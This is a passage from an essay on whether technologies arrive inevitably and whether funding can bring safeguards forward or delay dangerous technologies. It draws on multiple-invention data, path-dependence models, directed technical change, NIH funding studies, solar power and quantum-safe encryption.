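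Some of this spread comes from different definitions. A patent interference requires two people to claim substantively the same invention at nearly the same time, while Potter counts failed attempts. But much of it probably comes from differences in importance, because more people look for something when they can see that it would be valuable. In structural biology, the most popular cluster of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster, and papers on proteins that several teams had solved got 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

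Clancy shows that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years. At 10 per cent a year, that falls to 12 per cent. He concludes that the "main trunk" of knowledge is fairly secure, but that the smaller branches could have developed differently.

He is most concerned about ideas whose importance nobody could see at the time. Few people look for them, so one researcher who gives up may cause a long delay. Potter is less worried, because his list includes inventions whose importance people recognised only later, and its rate of multiples is still high. Potter calls this weak evidence, since he didn't separate those inventions from the rest.

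Many safeguards may belong to the group that worries Clancy. Plenty of people will look for a vaccine during a pandemic, but far fewer will work on protection against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. So even if determinists are right that a dangerous technology has many potential inventors, its safeguard may have few.

### What a multiple can and can't show

A multiple, in which several people independently invent the same thing, is good evidence that a particular inventor was replaceable. If Bell had fallen ill in 1876, people would almost certainly have had telephones within a few years. But a multiple is much weaker evidence that the telephone had to arrive in the 1870s, because Bell and Gray could both draw on the same decades of work on electricity and telegraphy, and both could see that there was money in sending messages. An essay in the newsletter Measure for Measure similarly notes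 that scientists who work independently of each other still depend on the same background knowledge.

Kelly reports that during the wartime race to release nuclear energy, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently found the four-factor formula, which predicts whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Secrecy kept the teams apart, so this is about as clear a case of independent discovery as history provides. But all six started from the discovery of fission, which chemists in Berlin published in early 1939. If fission had been discovered ten years later, six teams might still have found the formula at about the same time as one another, but a decade later than they did.

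This limits what a funder can learn from multiples. A small grant that takes one inventor out of a crowded field may change nothing. A programme that changes the shared conditions, by paying for instruments, training a generation of specialists or creating a market, affects everyone in the field. In the GPT-4 example, the missing prerequisite was cheap computing power, which became available after people had spent decades buying graphics chips for other purposes. We can't infer when the last prerequisite had to arrive from how soon the invention followed it.

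Lists of multiples also leave out inventions that nobody made. The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled several lists, 1,546 cases in all, and counted how many had two discoverers, three, four and so on. According to Kelly, the numbers followed a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that happen at random. Kelly takes this as a sign that individual inventors are interchangeable. But in a Poisson distribution, some possible inventions get no inventor. If each gets m successful inventors on average, the share that get none is e^(−m).

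In Potter's data, 38 per cent of completed inventions had more than one successful inventor. That implies an m of roughly 0.9, at which about 41 per cent of comparable possible inventions would have had no successful inventor during the period. The true share could well be lower, because people often stop work when a rival succeeds, which hides some multiples. It could also be higher, because some ideas attract far less interest than others. Either way, frequent multiples are compatible with many missed opportunities.

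The short gaps between rival inventors can mislead too. Kelly cites the economist Adam Jaffe's study of patent priority disputes. In 45 per cent of cases, both parties could prove that they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 per cent, within a year. But someone who thinks of an invention 15 years after its first inventor will usually find it already on sale and won't start a dispute, so the cases that reach the patent office are the ones with short gaps.

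When an idea seems far ahead of its time, historians have to guess how much later someone else would have found it. Walter Isaacson, Einstein's biographer, thinks somebody else would have found special relativity, but not for at least ten years. Kelly treats this as a fairly small exception to inevitability. But ten years is a long time to a funder, because in the example with known dates, bringing a safeguard forward by only two years removed nearly half of the risk.

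### Did isolated societies follow the same order?

Kelly offers the best numerical evidence that the order of inventions is fixed. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that people made independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. Twenty-two of them also appeared in the Americas. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region. The correlation was 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean an identical order.

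Some of the regularities, such as sewing coming before textiles, have obvious causes. But Kelly says that rock art appeared before sewing every time, and pottery before metalwork, although nobody knows why they had to come first.

A correlation of 0.93 leaves a lot of room for differences in order. Suppose we number the 53 innovations in the order one region made them, then divide them into five consecutive groups of ten and a last group of three. If another region made the inventions within each group in exactly the reverse order, the ordinary rank correlation between the two regions would still be 0.93. Such a figure shows that the broad order was similar over tens of thousands of years, but a funder can't use it to judge whether two technologies due in the same decade could change places.

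The list also includes only innovations that arose independently in all three regions. This restriction was sensible for comparing sequences, but it leaves out everything that people invented in only one place.

More recent separations provide evidence about shorter periods. Clancy describes research by Alessandro Iaria and colleagues on the First World War, which cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in the Central Powers. The share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. The titles of papers from the two sides then became less similar each year until the war ended, so scientists were gradually moving towards different subjects.

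Mathematicians in the Soviet Union and the United States worked in partial isolation from each other for much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whose study Clancy also reviews, found that American mathematicians did much less work than would be expected from their numbers in fields where the Soviet mathematicians Kolmogorov and Arnold had built a strong school. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had puzzled over one problem for 20 years. When he asked a Soviet colleague about it after the Cold War, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

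Clancy cautions that it is unclear whether the arrival of Soviet ideas greatly changed the quality of American mathematics, perhaps because the most important results had already reached the United States or because Americans had found them independently. But large communities of capable people can go two decades without making each other's discoveries.

### How an early lead can decide the winner

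The evidence so far has mostly been about whether and when people invent something, but economists who study path dependence ask which of several competing technologies people end up using. In 1989, W. Brian Arthur published a model in which chance can decide which one it is. This requires increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, for instance because engineers learn from experience or spare parts become easier to find.

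Suppose that buyers arrive one at a time and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Each buyer is equally likely to prefer A or B, and values the favourite at 20 and the other at 11. Each earlier user of a technology adds 2 to its value for everyone. Buyers therefore take their favourite unless the other technology has at least five more users.

Suppose the first nine buyers prefer A, B, A, A, B, A, A, A and A, and each takes their favourite, so A has seven users and B has two. If the tenth buyer prefers B, B is worth 20 + 4 = 24 to her, but A is worth 11 + 14 = 25, so she takes A. Every later buyer takes A too. With a different run of early buyers, B could have won just as easily. On average, it takes 25 buyers before one technology wins permanently.

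Early help therefore has a large effect. If a government buys two units of B before anyone else buys, B's chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 per cent. If it waits until A is seven or more users ahead, the same two purchases don't change the outcome, because A still leads by at least five and every later buyer chooses A.

A market can also settle on the worse technology. Suppose now that all buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each user, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. If everyone chose B, buyers from the fifth onwards would be better off than if everyone chose A. But the first buyer prefers A, and so does everybody after her, because B never gets the users that would improve it. Subsidies of 6 to the first buyer and 3 to the second would bring B level with A. Once 20 people had bought A, B would need subsidies totalling 126, spread over nine buyers,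 to catch up.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. If the benefit of extra users levels off, A's lead may never become large enough to win over people who prefer B. The model also leaves out companies that would sell B at a loss early on because they expected to profit later. Economists still argue about the usual example, the typewriter keyboard. *Perspectives on Path Dependence* retells Paul David's account, in which the designers arranged the keys to slow typists down and stop the mechanical parts from jamming, and the layout survived after jamming was no longer a problem. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence that a rival keyboard was any better.

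Nuclear reactors are a more important example. In a 1990 study, Robin Cowan examined why most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons. He attributed their success largely to the US Navy, which developed them for submarines. The light-water design was well ahead when electricity companies began to want reactors, and it was entrenched by the time rival designs were ready.

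One rival to the light-water reactor was the high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. According to Athenarium's blog article *Bandwagon jumping*, many experts thought it could be more efficient, more stable and safer. The physicist Freeman Dyson blamed its failure on buyers and sellers who joined the rush to light-water reactors after those reactors' "flying start" in submarines.

Cowan's view that light water was inferior to other designs is hard to establish. Hopes for the alternatives came mostly from calculations and small plants, while the faults of light-water reactors became visible because companies built hundreds of them. Larger gas-cooled reactors had mixed results. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors suffered long delays, and the high-temperature reactor at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado spent much of its short life shut down for repairs. Supporters can reply that these designs never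 had the investment and experience that improved light water. They may be right, but that also means there is no fair comparison between the designs.

The case still shows that a military decision about submarines probably shaped the civilian industry for decades. It doesn't show that people might never have developed nuclear power. Several reactor designs could have generated electricity from fission, and they differ in how they behave when something goes wrong. Someone who believes new capabilities are inevitable can accept all of this and still, if they want safer reactors, have reason to care which design gets the early orders.

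### Inventions that people left unused

If technologies appeared whenever their prerequisites did, we would expect few workable inventions to go unused. Drago lists several unused inventions in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize published by the Cosmos Institute. Like Mechanize, he has a stake in the argument, because he co-founded another start-up, Workshop Labs, and wants talented people to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them.

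Drago's best example is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but not on carts, although the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. A common explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. The example counts against the claim that certain technologies "must" emerge at a given stage of development, though it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as steep ground.

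He also mentions a Greek machine from the second century BC that calculated the movements of the heavens. Nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. These cases show that capabilities can vanish as well as arrive late. They are weaker evidence against mild determinism, because it applies only while research continues, and neither Rome nor the societies that followed it had anything like a modern research system.

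More recent societies have had the same problem. Bartolomeo Cristofori invented the fortepiano, the ancestor of the modern piano, in Italy around 1700. *Things and Theories* reports that more than 30 years passed before composers began to write for it. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, but biologists ignored them for 35 years, until three biologists independently rediscovered them within a few years of one another.

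On his website, The Technium, Kelly distinguishes the claim that somebody will eventually build one working example of an invention from the claim that many people will use it. He thinks that almost anything possible will get built once, including jetpacks and underwater homes, but that few such inventions will spread. How much a safeguard protects people usually depends on how many of them use it, so a determinist who shows only that a prototype will be built hasn't shown that it will protect anybody.

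### Do the critics refute Mechanize?

Drago's broadest complaint is that the Mechanize position is unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues say that people can't resist technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. They explain apparent exceptions, such as human cloning, by saying that the advantages would take decades or longer to appear. Drago suspects that they could always explain away an exception this way.

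The complaint is partly fair. They could answer it by naming the decisive technologies in advance and predicting how soon each should follow its prerequisites, but they don't. Still, their distinction isn't arbitrary. A country gives up much less by going without cloned babies than by going without gunpowder, and that probably affects how hard people try to develop each.

He also accuses them of acting against their own beliefs, since nobody needs to recruit engineers for an inevitable project. They have a good answer, because they openly say that automation is inevitable but that people can hasten it. But if a few engineers at one company can speed up a technology, engineers elsewhere can presumably speed up a safeguard, which is all that differential technological development requires.

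Other critics point to moments when the course of history depended on one person. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. He was right, and may have prevented a nuclear war. The critics argue that a few people and events have outsized effects, so small differences add up and histories diverge.

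Petrov's decision shows that events are contingent, but it is little evidence of which technologies people would have developed. If the war had come and research had survived it, the survivors might well have invented much the same things, perhaps a century later. If research had ended, that would not contradict mild determinism either, because the view applies only if research continues.

The example is much more relevant to the danger of an unprotected interval. In 1983, nuclear weapons existed without an adequate defence against them. Whether people survived that year depended on whether Petrov responded sensibly to a false alarm from a faulty satellite system. In the earlier model, decisions like his affect the annual chance of catastrophe, which can change even if every invention arrives on schedule.

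Printing is a better example for the critics, because it concerns a technology. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters, while a European printer needed only a few dozen letters. Movable type spread much faster and had much greater effects in Europe. A determinist can point out that both societies invented it, but the critics can reply that the invention had done little to make books cheap in China by 1200.

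### Which parts of a technology's history are fixed?

The historian Joseph D. Martin argues in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* that contingency in science is several distinct ideas rather than a single scale. The same is true of contingency in technology, and the evidence supports different conclusions about different ones.

**Eventual capabilities.** The case for mild determinism is good when many people can see that a capability would be valuable. Dozens of inventors tried to make electric light, and it is very hard to imagine research continuing for long without any of them succeeding. The case is weaker for capabilities that nobody is looking for. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, reaches a similar view for different reasons. He thinks existing technologies can be combined in a huge number of ways and that people explore these combinations rather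 haphazardly, which favours contingency. But the useful combinations may be a small share of the total, and people can often see where to look, so he expects the major technological paradigms to be found eventually.

Prerequisites fix some of the order in which technologies arrive, and the prehistoric record suggests that broad stages follow a fairly regular sequence. There is no good evidence that the order is fixed among technologies that don't depend on each other and are due within a few decades. Clancy expects that policy can have a big effect on the order.

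When several inventors are working on the same thing, as Bell and Gray were with the telephone, any one of them can do little to change when it arrives. In less crowded fields, delays of ten to thirty years are easy to find, even in modern science. Knowing that a technology will come also doesn't tell us much about when. *Timing Technology*, Gwern's essay on technology forecasts, gives the example of people who invested in Pets.com and eToys.com. They were right that Americans would buy huge quantities of pet food and toys online, but Amazon got the business.

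**Designs** vary most, although within limits. Kelly says that 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. He regards the electric light bulb as inevitable, but not any particular version of it. Inventors don't always reach different designs, however. Hall and Héroult arrived at the same process on opposite sides of an ocean. Where physics allows several workable designs, as it did with reactors, early purchases can decide which one people still use fifty years later.

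## Can funding change which technologies come first?

The US Navy probably determined which type of reactor generates most of the world's nuclear electricity, although it only wanted to power submarines. Steering research on purpose is harder. A funder who wants a particular safeguard has to get researchers to change their plans and work on it, and the money achieves little if someone else would have paid for the same work.

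Early economic models of climate change assumed that policy could not alter the rate of technological progress, so the main question for a government was how heavily to tax carbon, according to Hémous (2024) in *Green Innovation*. The theory of directed technical change drops that assumption and explains how prices, subsidies and market size determine which technologies people research.

### Why researchers follow the leader

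*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that runs on two inputs, which we can think of as clean and dirty energy. At the start of each period, every scientist chooses to work on either clean or dirty machines, depending on which she expects to bring her more profit. She has a fixed chance of improving a machine by a fixed proportion, and if she succeeds, she gets a patent that lasts one period.

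The expected profit from clean research, divided by the expected profit from dirty research, is

(η꜀/η_d) × (p꜀/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L꜀/L_d) × (A꜀/A_d).

Here η is the chance of success in each sector, p is the price of the sector's input, L is the number of workers who use its machines, and A is the average quality of those machines so far. The constant α is the share of income that goes to machines, which the paper sets at one third.

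The last three terms favour different sectors. A 10 per cent improvement is worth more on a good machine than on a poor one, which favours the more advanced sector. The less advanced sector produces less, so its input sells for a higher price, which favours that sector. The last term favours the sector with more workers, because an inventor can sell more machines there.

Suppose clean machines are half as good as dirty ones and scientists are equally likely to succeed with either. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution, ε, is 3, so when clean energy becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to dirty energy, buyers use about 3 per cent less of it relative to dirty energy. The quality term halves the reward for clean research and the price term doubles it, so they cancel and only market size matters. Most workers are in the dirty sector because its energy is cheaper, and this multiplies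 the reward for clean research by about 0.4.

Apart from a small correction for progress within the period, the expression reduces to (A꜀/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1)), which here is (1/2)^(4/3), or 0.40. Because this is below 1, every scientist works on dirty machines. By the next period those machines are further ahead, and the reward for clean research is even smaller. If nobody intervenes, clean machines never improve, and pollution eventually damages the environment beyond recovery.

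### A subsidy that can stop

Now suppose the government adds a subsidy to the profits from clean research. To attract the scientists, the subsidy has to be roughly 150 per cent, which multiplies those profits by about 2.5. Once the scientists have moved, clean machines improve by 2 per cent a year, the growth rate the paper assumes, and dirty machines stop improving.

The subsidy can shrink as clean machines catch up with dirty ones. When they are 80 per cent as good, a 35 per cent subsidy is enough. After about 35 years the two are equally good, and the government can stop paying, because scientists now earn more from clean research even without the subsidy and will keep choosing it.

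If the government ends the subsidy after ten years, however, clean machines are only 61 per cent as good as dirty ones. Scientists return to dirty research and the gap widens again, so the subsidy has produced ten years of improvements to clean machines without permanently changing the direction of research.

Starting late is also expensive. If the government waits ten years, the subsidy has to start at nearly 230 per cent and last about 45 years instead of 35. In one of the paper's simulations, which treats the two kinds of energy as very close substitutes and gives future generations almost full weight, a ten-year delay does as much harm as cutting consumption by 8.5 per cent in every period. Arthur's model of competing technologies also supported early help, but that help went to buyers.

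### What the result depends on

The subsidy can end only if the two inputs are good enough substitutes, which means ε must be at least 1.5 when α is one third. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, research still moves to the clean sector, but better clean machines make the whole economy richer, so it keeps using more dirty energy too. Preventing a disaster then takes permanent regulation. If ε is below 1, people need the two inputs together, and the only way to avoid disaster in the model is to stop economic growth.

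Substitutability also affects how fast the change happens. In the simulations, when ε is 10, clean energy provides 90 per cent of the total after 30 years. When ε is 3, reaching that share takes more than a century, even if every scientist switches immediately.

The result therefore fits substitute technologies, such as solar panels, much better than it fits other safeguards. Vaccines don't compete with viruses for customers, and seatbelts don't replace cars. For inputs that people use together, the theory predicts that research favours whichever is less advanced. This is encouraging when buyers want the protection for themselves, since faster cars make better brakes more valuable, but less so when the protection mostly benefits strangers, who aren't paying for it. A subsidy may then speed up the safeguard only while the subsidy lasts, though that may be enough for a funder trying to close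 a gap of a few years.

Another assumption is that each sector builds mainly on its own past work. If every improvement to a coal plant helped wind turbines just as much, neither technology could build up a lead. Acemoglu and colleagues find that their results still hold when the sectors borrow somewhat from each other, as long as a sector that is far enough ahead relies mostly on its own advances.

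The basic model also has only one government, but real scientists can work under several. In an earlier working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues added a second region and found that regulation in the rich North alone might prevent a global disaster if the inputs are close enough substitutes. This matters for the futility objection because, in that case, a country can steer world technology without everybody's agreement.

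In the version most favourable to determinists, dirty energy uses up a limited resource. As the resource runs out, its price rises, which may push scientists into clean research without any policy. If that happens, clean energy arrives anyway, and the government only influences when.

### Carmakers and the price of fuel

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested the theory on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), using data that covered 80 countries and several decades. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out minor inventions, they kept only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States.

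The effect of fuel prices is hard to isolate because an oil shock changes much else in the economy. An earlier study by David Popp found that energy prices affected energy-saving inventions in the United States between 1970 and 1994, but he used national totals, so other economic shocks might explain some of the pattern. Aghion and colleagues compared companies instead. Toyota sells a larger share of its cars in Japan than General Motors does, so a Japanese fuel tax matters more to Toyota. The researchers weighted each country's fuel prices by its importance to each company, then tested whether the companies most exposed to higher prices changed their research the most.

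Companies that faced higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Companies that already had many clean patents went on to produce more of them, and the same was true of dirty patents. Inventors also tended to follow the other companies in their country. So the study supports both parts of the theory, that researchers respond to incentives and that they tend to continue in the same direction.

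A patented car technology may never reach the road. A fuel tax also differs from a research grant because it works by changing what customers will buy. Some inventions are hard to classify, too. A more efficient petrol engine burns less fuel per mile but makes driving cheaper, so people may drive more.

The same tendency to continue along an existing path may affect research on artificial intelligence. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) found that the variety of topics in AI papers had stopped growing. Papers involving private companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and were more influential. Companies concentrated on deep learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data, and did less work on other methods and on the ethical and social effects of AI. This doesn't prove that companies caused the narrowing. But there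 is a plausible reason to expect research to narrow, because a researcher who keeps working on an unfashionable alternative gets only a small part of the benefit if it is later needed.

### The price of a change of topic

Academic scientists care about money too, but they can't easily switch specialties. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimates how much it costs to get them to change topics, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but it also runs competitions on topics it chooses, such as children's brain tumours, with roughly $2–3 million available in each.

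Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, measured how close each funding competition's topic was to a scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who entered. If scientists pass up a large sum for a topic slightly outside their field, it must take a lot of money to get them to change direction. Myers estimates that a 30 per cent change in a scientist's work would take about $4 million, more than any common NIH grant. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that similarity to past work affects the decision to enter far more than the sum on offer. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

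He also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but who had worse odds because of the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years.

That result doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that temporary subsidies have permanent effects, because the theory predicts the same result when a subsidy ends before the new field can compete on its own. A few million dollars will rarely get a field that far. Funders who want lasting change probably have to support the field for much longer, or pay to train students who haven't yet specialised. Myers says he knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories.

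In the published paper, though, Myers finds that targeted competitions attract more productive scientists, and that this may more than make up for the extra cost.

### When somebody else would have done the work

Suppose that a grant would bring a safeguard forward by *a* months if other people's plans stayed the same, but that others would have done a share *r* of the funded work without the grant. The grant then achieves only

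a(1 − r) months.

If *a* is 24 and *r* is 0.75, the real gain is six months. In the earlier example with known dates, the risk of catastrophe would then fall from 18 per cent to 16 per cent, rather than to 9.5 per cent.

Funders can easily apply this discount twice. If a funder has already estimated how much earlier the technology would arrive with the grant than through everyone else's work alone, that estimate accounts for displacement and needs no further discount.

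A grant's effect also depends on what the funders and scientists it displaces do instead. If another foundation would have paid for the same vaccine and now pays for better masks, the grant has indirectly helped produce masks. If the grant attracts scientists who would have worked on the dangerous technology, drawing them away is a benefit. In the model of clean and dirty research, the number of scientists is fixed, so each one who starts working on clean machines leaves one fewer to work on dirty ones.

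Public money could displace private research by paying for work a company was already doing or by helping the company's competitors. It could also increase private research by giving companies new ideas to develop. In that case *r* is negative and the grant achieves more than *a* months.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) found a way to tell which happens in medicine. The difficulty is that the NIH may give more money to promising areas, where companies would have made discoveries anyway. But the NIH's rules also give some areas extra money by chance. A panel of specialists ranks the applications in its own subject. Each NIH institute, which usually covers one group of diseases, then combines the rankings from many panels and funds applications in order until its budget runs out. An application that came tenth in its panel may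 succeed or fail depending on what the other panels happened to send the institute that year. Two areas with equally good applications can therefore receive different amounts.

The study followed 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and looked for related patents up to 2012. A windfall of $10 million led to about 2.0 more private patents that cited the funded research, and to 2.3 more private patents in the area as a whole. If public money had fully displaced private research, the second number would have been zero. The two numbers imply an *r* of about −0.15, but that figure is too precise because the study used different methods to link the two sets of patents to grants. Gains elsewhere, for instance from NIH-trained scientists who went to work for companies, may also have hidden some displacement.

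Still, this is good evidence that funding can increase the total amount of innovation in a field. It is weaker evidence that funders get the innovation they asked for, because about half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. That is good for medicine in general, but a problem for a funder who wants one technology to arrive before another. The research also took a long time to lead to patents. Within ten years, only about 20 per cent of grants from the early 1980s had produced research cited in a patent, although the figure was nearly twice as high for grants from the early 1990s. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5 per cent of grants had led to research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

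The NIH mostly pays for basic research, which companies have little reason to fund themselves, so the result may not apply to work that companies already want to do. Funding should displace the least other work when it goes to safeguards that hardly anybody else is working on.

### Solar power

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are the usual examples of accelerating a technology with money. Sandberg thinks each probably brought its goal forward by a decade or more, but he considers them poor guides because both were part of a contest between great powers and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. He prefers the example of solar power, which people supported as a substitute for fossil fuels, at first because they feared the fuels would run out and later because they worried about pollution and climate change.

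Many groups paid for the development of solar power. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Satellite builders became early customers because they needed a lightweight power source and could afford high prices. Governments increased research spending after the 1973 oil crisis. In 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years and passed the cost on to electricity customers. Chinese companies then built very large factories to supply Germany and other subsidised markets.

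The price of panels fell along a learning curve, dropping by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever shipped doubled. Price is therefore roughly proportional to x^(−0.32), where x is the total number shipped. After ten doublings, when that total has grown about a thousandfold, the price is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its original level.

The first orders matter most on such a curve, because doubling the total takes only 1 more unit of panels when the world has 1, but 1,000 more when it has 1,000.

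Suppose solar power can compete with coal once total shipments of panels have doubled ten times. If satellite builders and others who would buy panels without subsidies double the total every four years, this takes 40 years. If subsidies shorten each doubling to two and a half years, it takes 25 years, 15 years sooner.

This calculation assumes that the shipments caused the price to fall. Part of the fall may have come from progress that would have happened anyway, such as in the manufacture of computer chips, which are also made of silicon. When shipments grow steadily, we can't tell from the price alone whether it is falling with experience or with time. If half of the percentage fall in the subsidised case was due to time, the price would have reached the same level without subsidies in about 31 years, so the subsidies gained about six years. Lower prices also increase sales, which makes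 cause and effect even harder to separate.

So no single estimate of how much sooner policy made solar power cheap is convincing. The silicon cell already existed and satellite builders wanted it, so it is hard to believe that solar power would never have become cheap without policy support. A mild determinist can accept this and still support the subsidies, because each year of delay in replacing coal plants adds carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

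### Encryption before the quantum computer

Quantum-safe encryption is an attempt to have a safeguard ready before the danger arrives, unlike solar power, which came long after people started burning coal. Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages depends on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring very large numbers. In 1994, before anyone had built even a small quantum computer, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large one could factor such numbers quickly.

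The US standards agency, NIST, opened a public competition for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. By then, Google's Chrome browser and Apple's messaging service had begun using one of the new methods. In March 2025, NIST chose another method as a backup in case someone finds a weakness in the main one.

The early start left time to catch mistakes. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, one of the candidates, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If the danger had arrived first, governments might have had to adopt something like SIKE in a hurry.

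Most of the remaining work is the slow replacement of old software and equipment. In 2022 the US government set a target of removing most of the risk by 2035. The delay matters because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once a suitable machine exists. Suppose the changeover takes eight years and some secrets have to last ten. If the quantum computer arrives in year 15, a spy could read messages sent between years 5 and 8 before their ten years were up, even though the changeover ended seven years earlier.

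Displacement probably differs between parts of this work. Sandberg mentions that the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to get such encryption in place, so a small foundation that paid for another new method would probably add little. It might achieve more by helping hospitals replace equipment that nobody else wants to deal with.

### When does acceleration work?

Sandberg lists the conditions that favour speeding up a safeguard. People should be able to judge its effects, which is easiest when it acts directly on the problem. There should be several independent funders, so that one funder's mistake isn't fatal. More effort should be able to produce progress, ideally because a working technical core already exists. Research policy must be able to make a difference. The safeguard must reduce the risk and spread easily, and it must be possible to make the safeguard itself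 safe.

| Condition | Solar power | Quantum-safe encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Effects easy to judge | Mostly | Yes |
| Several independent funders | Yes | Yes |
| Existing technical core | Silicon cells from 1954 | Mathematical methods, some from the 1970s |
| Research policy makes a difference | Yes, but it also took subsidies for buyers | Yes for the methods, less for their adoption |
| Reduces the risk directly | Only where it replaces fossil fuels | Yes, except for messages already recorded |
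| Safe in itself | Mostly | Only after years of attempts to break it |

Both cases fit the conditions fairly well, but they were chosen partly because they went well, so they can't show how often projects that meet the conditions succeed. They do suggest that research grants are often only part of the cost. Solar power needed customers for decades, and encryption needs millions of organisations to install it. Sandberg notes that green technology has usually needed support beyond shared goals and competition.

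His condition about independent funders also has a drawback, because each funder makes less difference when others might back the same project. Suppose that five funders consider a useful project and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of backing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, so the project is fairly safe from any one funder's bad judgement. But if one funder commits, there was already an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the other four would have backed the project, so the commitment raises its chances by only 13 percentage points. If nobody else would consider the project, the same commitment raises its chances from zero to 100 per cent. Displacement is therefore one reason to agree with Sandberg's remark that it is often a good sign when a technology is unglamorous, since fewer other funders are likely to consider it.

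## Can a dangerous technology be delayed when others would build it?

A grant for a safeguard achieves less if another funder would have paid for the same work. Many people reason similarly about dangerous technologies and conclude that they may as well build them. In July 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that if Britain shut down its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes him as an example of a common way to justify dubious actions.

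### When a replacement is waiting

Bostrom describes a technology that would bring a small benefit to its maker and a larger harm to everybody. Choosing not to build it looks pointless if somebody else is certain to do so.

To find out what difference a person makes, we have to compare what happens if she acts with what happens if she doesn't, including what other people do in her absence. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, she saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. He applies the same comparison to harmful work, so an engineer at a petrochemical company makes other people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than it would with her replacement. MacAskill doesn't extend this defence to hired killers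 or concentration camp guards.

Refusing to work on a dangerous technology usually makes some difference, even if somebody else builds it. If a weapons laboratory's best candidate turns down a job, the laboratory hires its second choice, who may be slower. In the example with known dates, where the danger arrives in year 10 and the safeguard in year 14, delaying the laboratory by six months would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 18 per cent to 16 per cent.

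Refusing a job can also set off a chain of replacements. Todd (2012) points out that the person hired instead leaves a vacancy elsewhere, which a third person fills, and so on. If the laboratory's second choice would otherwise have developed vaccines, some of the harm from the refusal falls on vaccine research, unless the person who refused takes up that work instead.

When everybody uses this argument, the outcome depends on what each expects the others to do. Suppose five countries could build Bostrom's technology, H is ten times as large as B, and all five governments care about everybody's welfare. By the same comparison as before, abstaining is better for each of them unless it is more than 90 per cent sure that somebody else will build the technology. Nobody builds it if all five expect the others to abstain, but all five build it if each is more than 90 per cent sure that somebody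 else will. In the second case, each government is right that abstaining alone would not have stopped the technology from being built.

These governments need only a way to reassure one another, such as inspections, but selfish governments may need more. Suppose the technology harms each country by 2 units and benefits the first to build it by 3. A country that builds while the others abstain gains a net 1, although the five countries together lose 7. Reassurance makes no difference, because each country wants to build even if it trusts the others completely. They would have to agree on a penalty for building that is greater than 1.

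### Glover's scientist and the hundred bandits

In his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons (Polish translation: *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003). The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover thinks this excuse is hard to answer for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences.

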